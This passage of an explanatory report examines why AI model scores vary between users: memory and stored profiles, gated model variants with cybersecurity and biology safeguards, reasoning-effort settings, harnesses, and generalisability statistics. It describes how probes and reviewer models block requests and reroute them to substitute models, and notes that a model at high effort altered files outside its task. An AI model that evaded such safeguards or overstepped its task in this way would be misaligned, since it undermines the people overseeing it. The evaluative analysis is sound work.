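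For a doctor's surgery or an employer, what often matters most is how well the person and the model perform together, but a single combined score does not show how they achieved that result. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing people with and without AI cannot distinguish between kinds of gain. A person may have copied the model's answer, or each may have contributed something the other lacked. Scoring the model alone and keeping the conversations, as Chang and colleagues did, makes it easier to tell.

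### Whether better models narrow the gap between users

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason to expect better models to narrow the gap. They assume that people improve a prompt until further effort is no longer worth the trouble. The quality of the result is then

$$Q=1-\frac{k}{\theta s}$$

where 1 is a perfect result, $k$ is the cost of effort, $\theta$ is now the model's capability and $s$ is the user's skill. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and two users have skills of 0.8 and 0.4. With a model of capability 0.5, they reach 0.75 and 0.50. With a model of capability 1, they reach 0.875 and 0.75, so the gap between them halves.

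Their experiment supported this prediction. Moving from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers significantly more than stronger ones. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with lower ability gained most from AI, although those with higher ability still did best overall.

The gap between skilled and unskilled users narrows partly because performance on these tasks has an upper limit. Nobody can score above 100% or do better than a perfect copy of a picture, so skilled users have less room to improve. Open-ended work has no such limit. If a new model can do a month of data analysis, someone who knows which analysis to request and how to check it may gain far more than someone who only uses the model to summarise emails.

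None of these experiments tests that possibility directly. Shao and colleagues found large differences between workers using agents from early 2026, so user skill still mattered with fairly recent systems. But they did not give the same workers older and newer versions of an agent, which would show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

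## How memory and user profiles change answers

A skilled user gives a model the facts it needs, but has to retype them in every new conversation. Chat services now supply some of these facts through personalisation, which automatically adjusts answers using stored information about the user. This can help someone who would otherwise forget to mention an important fact. It also means that the model may receive different text when two people paste in the same question.

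### How stored information reaches the model

The stored text can take four forms. Custom instructions are details that users write about themselves, such as their job and preferred tone. Saved facts are short notes that the software extracts from conversations, often without the user asking. Past chats are the conversations themselves. A profile summary is a description of the user that a language model writes from a long history.

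When a user asks a question, the service selects which stored information to include with it. Custom instructions and a short list of saved facts can be included in full, but a long chat history may not fit. To choose among past chats, the software converts the question and each chat into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then adds the chats whose embeddings are closest to the question's, placing them before the question.

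A stored note can make an answer worse if it is similar to the question but not relevant to it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help with sleep. Without memory, the model might suggest rain sounds or slow piano music. If the service has stored a note that this user likes music with a strong rhythm, the software adds it to the prompt because the note and the request are both about audio. The words about rhythm make the names of energetic tracks more probable, so the model may recommend fast music to someone who wants to sleep.

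Feng and colleagues found that irrelevant stored preferences changed the probabilities a model gave to words. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, these preferences made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the reply shifted towards party ideas.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had memory features by early 2026, and that such features are often on by default. The details change quickly. According to *Personalization Double Binds* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues), in spring 2025 ChatGPT relied mainly on a list of saved facts that users could inspect and edit, while Gemini drew on a user's Google searches. ChatGPT can now use a person's full conversation history.

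Many users don't know what a service has stored. Of the 400 ChatGPT users in that study, 68% had not known the list of saved facts existed, and one participant said nothing on the list was true. Users can't reliably find out by asking the chatbot. When users had put their names in their custom instructions, ChatGPT still replied 39% of the time that it didn't know the name. An evaluator therefore has to see the inserted text to know what a model received.

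### The field test with 800 users

The college medicine question that drew all four possible answers was one of 13 prompts in a field test, in which real users put set questions to a model through their own accounts. Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants switched memory on, pasted each prompt into a new chat and copied the answer back. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also ran a stateless test, in which each question goes to the model on its own, with no memory of any user.

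Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, haircuts and credit cards. On all nine, the field answers varied more than the stateless ones on each of three measures, including the number of different suggestions. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of stateless answers but 35% of field answers, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. These are matters of taste, so more variety is not a fault.

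The other four prompts came from benchmarks. Two were medicine questions from MMLU, one of which asked how blood pressure in a capillary in the neck compares with that in a capillary in the knee. Two came from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. On the medicine questions, the field answers varied more than the stateless answers and included options that never appeared in the stateless test. The pattern was harder to judge on the ETHICS questions because they had only two possible answers.

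Wang and colleagues simulated users because running a whole benchmark through hundreds of personal accounts would have been too expensive. They gave each model 514 MMLU questions ten times, adding a different invented profile or borrowed chat history each time. The scores varied more than they did over ten stateless runs, which included no profile or history. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was comparable to the 3.7 percentage points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, where the top two were 0.6 points apart. For Gemini, every simulated user's score was lower than every stateless score. The researchers conclude that personalisation can change scores enough to reorder the leaderboard completely.

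### Whether memory caused the spread

The evidence from real users on questions with right answers is limited to four hand-picked prompts, on which answers given without memory or a user profile already varied. These prompts show that answers can vary more in real use, but not how often this happens on an ordinary exam.

The simulation covers far more questions, but the gap between the best and worst of ten scores is larger than the usual difference between users. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap will average about 3.1 standard deviations, so a gap of 3.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. An average over ten users would vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1.2/√10, or 0.4 points. The ranking of models would change only if the same users affected different models differently, because a chat history that lowers every model's score by two points would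 not change their order.

Wang and colleagues also report that, on 23% of the questions, borrowed histories led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Some new answers would appear by chance. If a particular wrong answer has a 5% chance of appearing in any stateless run, the probability that it is absent from ten such runs and then appears in another ten is 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or 24%. A second set of ten stateless runs would show how much of the 23% is due to chance.

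The chat histories came from randomly chosen conversations that other people had, so the model received a long, mostly irrelevant text before an exam question. Gemini's lower scores could therefore be due to distraction rather than adjustment to a particular person.

The field test has a different problem. The stateless test used the bare model, whereas participants used a chat product, which may add hidden instructions and tools of its own. If $V$ is some measure of how much the answers vary, the difference between the two tests has two parts:

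$$V_{\text{field}}-V_{\text{stateless}}=(V_{\text{fresh}}-V_{\text{stateless}})+(V_{\text{field}}-V_{\text{fresh}})$$

Here $V_{\text{fresh}}$ is the variation among answers from fresh accounts in the same product, with no past chats, saved facts or custom instructions. The first bracket is the effect of the product and the second is the effect of what it has stored about its users. Wang and colleagues measured only the total.

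The field test lacked a control in which fresh accounts were given the same prompts, the same number of times and during the same weeks. Those accounts would also need to be in similar places. When participants asked for restaurants, 59% of ChatGPT's answers and 81% of Gemini's were local, excluding answers that listed only chains. A service can often estimate a user's location from the internet connection, so even a new account may not hide where the user is.

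The existing data would allow a partial check, because only 238 of the 400 ChatGPT users had any saved facts. If the medicine answers varied just as much among the other 162, saved facts could not be the main cause of the variation, although custom instructions might still contribute.

Two practical problems add some uncertainty. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who began the survey finished it, and some of those who left were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account. People who guard their privacy may have less stored information, so the sample could overstate the effect of memory. The researchers also checked 32 working links to participants' conversations and found that four contained earlier messages, against the instructions. Those messages gave the model extra context unrelated to memory.

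### Little adjustment by race or gender

*Personalization Double Binds* appears to use the same 800 users, so it isn't an independent replication. It tested 22 predictions about how answers would differ by users' race and gender, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Both chatbots clearly suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested slightly richer neighbourhoods and credit cards with slightly higher fees to men than to women.

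Some of the variation in recommendations did not match the users. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. Recommendations based on stored information would probably have fitted the recipients better, so chance or the product's own settings are more likely explanations. But a chatbot might ignore race, gender and sexuality and still adjust to a person's job or hobbies.

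The researchers then repeated the test with simulated users who stated their race or gender, and the differences were much larger. GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated man. It recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and to 6% of simulated White users. In the field test, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one person out of 400.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, invented profiles tended to produce more varied answers than real accounts on the recommendation questions, but less varied answers on the medicine questions. The ten-user simulation may therefore have overstated or understated the spread that real users would see on a full exam.

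### When a user's history displaces a fact

More variety does not by itself mean more mistakes. Sun and colleagues use a stricter definition of harm, which compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's history. Let $\hat a(q)$ be the model's most likely answer to question $q$ alone, $\hat a(q,h)$ its most likely answer when it also receives history $h$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. Personalisation has caused an error when

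$$\hat a(q)=a^*\quad\text{and}\quad \hat a(q,h)\neq a^*$$

The researchers looked for such errors by pairing each of 500 chat histories with a factual question on a similar subject whose answer was not in the history. They tested three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and four ways of supplying the history, including retrieved chats and profile summaries. The models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the model and method.

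The models could probably have answered most of these questions. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the history was likely to interfere with a factual answer, and in those cases they removed the change the history had made to the model's internal activity. This raised the score on factual questions to between 75% and 86% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Scores fell as the researchers supplied more of the history, which also supports the view that the history was suppressing correct answers.

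However, the prompts told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history". A model that followed this instruction might reply that the history didn't contain the answer, and the researchers would have counted that as wrong. Commercial assistants don't necessarily receive this instruction. The main results also omit the models' scores without history, so they don't show directly how many errors meet the definition. Because the researchers picked the questions most likely to cause confusion, the scores are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

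A second experiment has a similar weakness. Small language models played students, and larger ones taught them the answers to 100 factual questions. Students with personalised teachers were afterwards on average 10.5% less accurate than those with ordinary teachers. But the ordinary teachers were prompted to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teachers were prompted to answer concisely from the chat history. The ordinary teachers' fuller explanations could account for much of the difference.

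### Preferences that do not apply

Feng and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a stored preference matters. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with preferences and gives each pair one of three labels. The model should ignore a preference for strong rhythms when the user wants to sleep. It should let a preference dominate when the user's request clearly calls for it, and let it support the answer when general suggestions would be useful too. These are the percentages of pairs that people and models classified correctly:

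| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

The models were much worse at ignoring an irrelevant preference than at using a relevant one, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people classified the whole set correctly 73% of the time, while no model exceeded 6%.

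Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table only partly supports this, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all. The benchmark measures whether an answer suits the user's purpose, not whether it is factually correct, so a low score doesn't imply a low score on an exam.

Their proposed remedy works backwards from the user's wording. If $i$ is what the user wants, $q$ the request and $m$ the stored preferences, then by Bayes' rule

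$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

The last term is how likely this user is to want $i$ before making any request. The term before it is how likely someone who wanted $i$ would be to word the request this way. Suppose that when a fan of strong rhythms wants audio, they want rhythmic audio 60% of the time and calm audio the other 40%. Suppose also that someone who wanted rhythmic audio would ask simply for help with sleep only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who wanted calm audio. If the fan asks simply for help with sleep, the probability that they want rhythmic audio is (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 13%, so the model should ignore the preference.

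Feng and colleagues approximated this calculation by having a model rank the possible intentions. They tested the method on failures from a commercial assistant. The model handled every preference correctly in 48% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 73% with the ranking method. When the prompt only added a reminder to judge relevance, the figure was 13%.

### Agreement in advice and debate

A stored profile may also hint at what the user would like to hear, which could make a model more sycophantic. Kelley and Riedl tested this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), using nine models and 500 invented profiles that listed traits such as age, education and personality. They separated a model's tone from its position, because a reply can comfort a user without accepting that the user is right.

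Profiles made the replies more comforting and more tentative, but their effect on the models' positions depended on the kind of conversation. In answers to 250 requests for personal advice, models given a user profile accepted the user's view of the problem less often, and used the user's traits to offer another explanation of it. Another 250 questions came from people who had asked an online forum whether they were to blame for a conflict and had been judged at fault. In answers to these, profiles changed the tone but not how much responsibility the models assigned to the user.

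In debates, profiles made the models more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl suggest that an adviser uses personal details to make a diagnosis, while a debating partner sees them as a reason to preserve the relationship. The training text presumably contains examples of both.

They also ran ten-round debates in which one copy of a Qwen model defended a position and another attacked it. The defender gave up its position significantly more often when the attacker built its arguments around invented personal experiences. This is weak evidence about stored memory, because the invented experiences changed the arguments as well as the information about the user.

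On difficult exam questions, the profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy. A user's objection had more influence than the user's identity. This is much more reassuring than Sun and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed. Kelley and Riedl gave the models a short description without telling them how to use it, while Sun and colleagues gave them long, confusingly similar histories and told them to answer from those. A brief profile may do little harm to factual answers even if a long, poorly chosen history does a lot.

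### Changes in the stated reasoning

Memory can also alter the reasons a model gives while leaving its conclusion plausible. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 422 questions that have no single right answer and do not depend on who is asking. For example, a model asked about a workplace dispute might discuss legal risk. If it instead discusses the user's feelings because a stored note mentions a disability, its priorities have changed for no good reason.

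The researchers had a language model assign each step of the stated reasoning to a category of value, such as preventing harm or attending to personal experience. They compared the steps given with and without a stored note and counted those whose category differed. If one step out of three changes category, the drift is one third.

The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Irrelevant notes about the user increased the drift in all four, by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations above ordinary variation between runs. Notes about disability or being transgender tended to have the largest effects. Meaningless filler, such as extra punctuation, did not significantly increase the drift in the two models used to validate the measure.

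Filler is a weak control because it has no content, so it doesn't show how much any meaningful but irrelevant sentence would distract the model. The measure also covers only the reasoning a model writes out, which may not match the process that produced its answer. The questions have no right answers, so drift is not the same as error. Human raters did find the affected answers less helpful and more distracted, which suggests some practical harm.

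### Questions that need memory

Half the questions in Sun and colleagues' benchmark depend on details from the user's earlier conversations, so a model without that history could do little more than guess. With the history, the models answered 24% to 50% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and method. Removing the history's influence to protect factual answers usually lowered these scores, in one case from 35.6% to 25.6%.

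Memory can matter even when a question seems complete. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller to buy for a headache. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for many people, but it would increase her risk of serious bleeding. A model with a stored note about her medication can advise her against ibuprofen without having to ask what she takes, even if she doesn't realise that the warfarin is relevant.

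People's preferences partly follow this distinction. In a separate survey of 1,200 people for *Personalization Double Binds*, 66% wanted a personalised answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted one when asking for a short program to calculate a factorial. The chatbots didn't always personalise answers when people wanted them to. In the field test, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 participants who asked for five cuisines.

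A standard exam has no questions that require facts about the user, so it can measure most of the harm from memory but almost none of the benefit. Suppose that 20% of a person's questions depend on stored facts, and that memory raises accuracy on these from 10% to 50% but lowers it on the rest from 90% to 85%. The person's overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 5, or four percentage points, while an exam would show only the five-point loss. At these rates, memory helps anyone for whom more than about 11% of questions depend on stored facts. Someone who uses the chatbot only to check historical dates would get more accurate answers with memory switched off.

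## When users are served different systems under one name

Memory changes the text a model receives. A provider can also change the software it offers under a product's name, so that two people who choose the same product and send the same text use different systems. People usually call the whole system a model, but strictly a model is only the trained weights. The system also includes the instructions, tools, safeguards and settings that the provider puts around the model.

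Users can get different answers because the model responds to information about them, or because the provider serves them a different version of the model. Claude 3 Opus refused to discuss bombs with Alexei because of his biography. If a provider gives a hospital a version with fewer restrictions than the public gets, the hospital may receive better answers to identical text. In the formula for a user's expected score, Alexei's biography is part of $c$ and the hospital's version is part of $s$.

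### Access for verified users

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations and the probe's results to determine which to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

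With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on an older version of the Firefox browser. Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. A security researcher without special access could reasonably conclude that the new model was no better than the old one at writing exploits.

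The two versions also differed on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, which is near the limit of what chance could explain. Interruptions by Fable's safeguards are another plausible cause, because some tasks involve computational biology or getting more speed out of AI chips, which are close to the subjects the safeguards cover.

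OpenAI also restricts its flagship. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will review code for security and fix flaws, but it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Only a small group of trusted testers can use the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In September, OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards within weeks through Daybreak, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, came from a version without the public safeguards.

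An access tier can change the weights too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, without its system-level safeguards. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to refuse less and perform better on certain tasks. In a test of advanced security requests, the standard version of Sol responded to 1.5%, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%.

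Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference because Sol had also learned to refuse such requests during training. OpenAI uses both kinds of protection, along with later detection of misuse. The test counted responses whether or not they worked, so the 95% doesn't measure skill.

### Switching to another model

Besides Opus 4.8, the newer Opus 5 also serves as a substitute. As of October 2026, Fable 5 and 5.1 send it blocked questions about biology and chemistry, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice, and the service labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the substitute until the user switches back.

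The safeguards check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. A note from an old conversation can therefore trigger a switch to a different system, even if the new question alone would not. The user's history then affects which system answers as well as the context it receives.

Whether Opus answers a blocked request also depends on how someone reaches the model. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software through the API get a substitute only if they have set one up. Otherwise, the request stops.

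The user's account may also matter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes efforts to block fewer legitimate requests, partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". Anthropic could then block a request from one user but allow the same request from another.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average says little about specialists. If $f_u$ is the share of user $u$'s questions that the safeguards block, the user's expected score is

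$$S_u=(1-f_u)\,A+f_u\,B$$

Suppose the chosen model's accuracy on the questions it answers, $A$, is 90%, and the substitute's accuracy on the rest, $B$, is 70%. A history teacher with 2% of her questions blocked would get correct answers to 89.6% of them. A virologist with 60% blocked would get correct answers to 78%, or only 36% through an API connection with no substitute.

At first, some requests to Fable 5 about advanced AI development silently went to a less capable model, and Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic apologised after researchers complained and made the switches visible to users. Before that change, a user who got a poor reply could reasonably have blamed Fable 5 for another model's work.

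### Subscriptions, reasoning effort and age

Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The scores in OpenAI's launch table for Astra are the highest each model reached at any effort level. A user whose subscription or settings provide less effort may not get the same performance.

OpenAI announced Astra for its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers but reserved a version called GPT-6 Astra Pro for the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Employees on an Enterprise plan could not use Astra until an administrator switched it on.

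A higher effort setting does not always improve a model's score. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. Anthropic found that at higher settings the model solved more of the problems but also made small changes to files outside the task, which the test counts as failures.

Some chat services also apply stricter settings to accounts they judge to belong to people under 18. Suppose such a setting prevents a model from naming prescription drugs for quitting smoking. A 40-year-old mistaken for a teenager would get less complete advice without having mentioned her age. Persona tests that state an age in the prompt, as the smoking study did, would miss the effect of a setting attached to the account.

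### One model in two harnesses

The software around a model can affect its score even when no user is involved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A program called a harness passes each state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on the same day.

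The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. As a game proceeds, the model has to decide what to write down in notes that it can use later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in per cent:

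| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are the best from each. The test set-up, not the user, caused this difference. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve.

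Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

Sol would also have scored higher with a more favourable harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining reasoning and condensing conversations. Tripling Sol's 7.8% gives about 23%, so Astra would probably still have been far ahead, although OpenAI's result may not cover the same games.

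Ordinary users have harnesses too, because a chat service or programming tool also controls what a model retains from earlier work. When Astra launched, OpenAI's programming tool Codex had an experimental feature, which users had to switch on, that let the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Two programmers with the same subscription could therefore have been using different systems, though a gap on unfamiliar games doesn't measure how much the feature would help with their code.

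### Whether a refusal lowers capability

A refusal limits what a user can get but doesn't change the model's weights. A report on the system would therefore count it as a loss of capability, while a report on the model would not. For example, Fable 5.1's weights can produce exploits, but the public system offers roughly what Opus 4.8 can do.

Anthropic tests Mythos to assess the underlying capability and Fable to assess what the public will experience. Someone estimating how dangerous the weights could be needs the results for Mythos, because an attacker might get around the safeguards. Anthropic considers this extremely difficult but not impossible. A company deciding whether to buy Fable for security work needs the results for Fable.

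Refusals that a model learned in training are harder to interpret because they are part of the weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests than Sol, but its answers don't prove that Sol had the same skills, because the extra training was also meant to improve performance. A fair test would need to separate the effect of fewer refusals from the effect of greater skill.

Even a careful table of results can put different systems under one name. On a medical test in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its competitors, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, the scores under Fable's name came from Mythos. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions. The footnotes disclose this, but a reader who skipped them would think that the public version of Fable wrote exploits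 that it blocks.

### What identifies the system tested

To identify the system behind a score, an evaluator has to record:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the interface, because even GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly different in ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the version that developers use
- the account's subscription, verified status and any age setting
- which safeguards were active, whether automatic switching was on, and which model produced each reply
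- the reasoning effort, and any limit on time or number of steps
- the system prompt, the tools and the harness, including what the harness carries over from one step to the next
- whether memory was on, and what stored text the service inserted.

Limiting the number of steps a system can take can affect its performance as much as changing the model. On OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, which allowed 300 turns per attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but it scored 11.5% in a run with similar settings that hit the limits less often.

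An outside evaluator can't record everything on the list, because providers usually hide their system prompts and may not reveal how they judge an account. Running the test through an API removes some of these unknowns, but the result may not hold for the chat service most people use.

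## How to measure the effect of the user on a score

Suppose an evaluator has recorded exactly which system she tested. If two users then ask it the same questions and get different scores, the difference comes from the users or from chance. To distinguish the users' effect from chance, she needs repeated runs and some statistical methods, most of which psychologists developed decades ago for testing people.

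### Whether a score means the same for every user

A test has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing under all testing conditions. Psychologists usually check this across groups of people. According to *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of an intelligence test for children, a test should show differences between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures. An arithmetic test full of questions about baseball would fail, because a child who doesn't know the rules would do worse than one who does, even if they were equally good at arithmetic.

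*Position* (2025), which argues that AI systems need tests of their own instead of tests designed for people, gives the formal definition published by the psychometrician William Meredith in 1993:

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $\xi$ is the attribute, $y$ is a particular level of it, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. The equation holds if, among people with the same level of the attribute, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their score.

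When a model takes a test, the user is one of the testing conditions, which makes invariance easier to check than it is between groups of people. Two groups of children may differ in ability, so a psychologist who finds a gap between their scores has to compare children of equal ability before calling the test biased. A model's weights are the same for every user. If the rest of the system is also the same, and the questions are objective and fully stated, any difference in score between users beyond chance shows that the score is not invariant.

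Interpreting such a gap is harder. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a test given to the same models in different languages. Psychologists normally look for biased questions by checking whether groups of equal ability do equally well on each one. The paper argues that equal ability is ill-defined here, because the language itself affects how well models do overall. It instead checks whether the questions fall in the same order, for example from easiest to hardest, in every language.

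Dialects raise the same difficulty. When GPT-4o scores lower in African American English, one evaluator could say that the test understates its ability, and another that its ability is lower in that dialect. Which interpretation to use depends on the purpose of the test, not on the scores. Someone comparing two models in general would treat the user's effect as an error to average out, while someone choosing a model for speakers of the dialect would treat it as the result.

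### Splitting a score into its sources

When invariance fails, an evaluator also needs to know by how much, and generalisability theory provides a way to measure this. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) traces the theory to a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser.

When a pupil writes one essay and one teacher marks it, the mark depends on the pupil, the topic, the teacher and luck. The pupil's "universe" score is the average mark she would get over all the topics and teachers that the examiners would accept. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, worked out how well a set of observations estimates this score when two features of the procedure, such as topic and teacher, vary at once. Researchers first estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in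 marks, then use the estimates to design a more efficient test. If teachers disagree a lot but topics hardly matter, the examiners should add a second marker before they add a second essay.

For a single model, the result of run $r$ of question $q$ for user $u$ in wording $w$, counted as 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, can be written as

$$Y_{quwr}=\mu+Q_q+U_u+W_w+(QU)_{qu}+(QW)_{qw}+(UW)_{uw}+E_{quwr}$$

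Here $\mu$ is the overall average. $Q_q$ is how much easier the question is than average, and $U_u$ and $W_w$ are how much better the model does for this user and with this wording. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(QU)_{qu}$ is strongly negative if a user's self-description makes the model refuse one question but not the others, as when a self-described safecracker asked about the Greek parliament. $E_{quwr}$ is variation due to chance. For simplicity, the equation leaves out any three-way interaction among question, user and wording.

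If all the users ask the same $N$ questions in the same wording, $R$ times each, the variance of their scores is

$$\sigma_U^2+\sigma_{UW}^2+\frac{\sigma_{QU}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{NR}$$

The first three terms together are the user variance on that test, and the last is chance. Repeating the questions reduces only the chance term. Adding questions also reduces the third term, the interaction between question and user, but does not change the first two. The second term is included because the chosen wording may suit some users better than others. An evaluator needs more than one wording to separate this term from the first.

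### What researchers have measured so far

Evaluators have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests 22 models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers all the similar questions that might have been in the set. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

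The separation is useful because two sets of questions can have the same average score but differ in how consistent the results are. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. A user's result is therefore more likely to change when they repeat a logic question than when they repeat a penguin question.

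Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated more of the sources of uncertainty. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score. All terms involving prompt wording together accounted for only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources.

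These low figures are consistent with the large losses that researchers have found with dialect and second-language English, because a variance estimate covers only the kinds of variation the researcher included. Messing required his wordings to keep the task, answer format and inserted content the same, so his result is weak evidence about users who write in beginner's English.

The choice of judge can affect a score much more than the wording of the prompt. In a safety test where language models judged whether replies were acceptable, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. An evaluator who uses a single model to judge the replies different users get could therefore mistake a quirk of the judge for a difference between the users, especially if the judge can see who asked.

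None of these analyses includes the user as a source of variance. *DEPART* (2026) comes close, because it includes the language of the question. The interaction between model and language accounted for 7% to 9% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 4.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Some models did unusually well or badly in particular languages, and none of the measured features explained why. If models' scores depend on the user in the same way, the best model for one person may not be the best for another, and averaging over users will hide this.

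The name of a source of variance can also mislead. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the contributor who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance, more than the model's architecture did. They warn that this is not the effect of a person, since "contributor" also covers differences in documentation, availability and training. In a field test, "user" similarly covers differences in wording, cues, stored text and account settings.

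### A worked example with ten users

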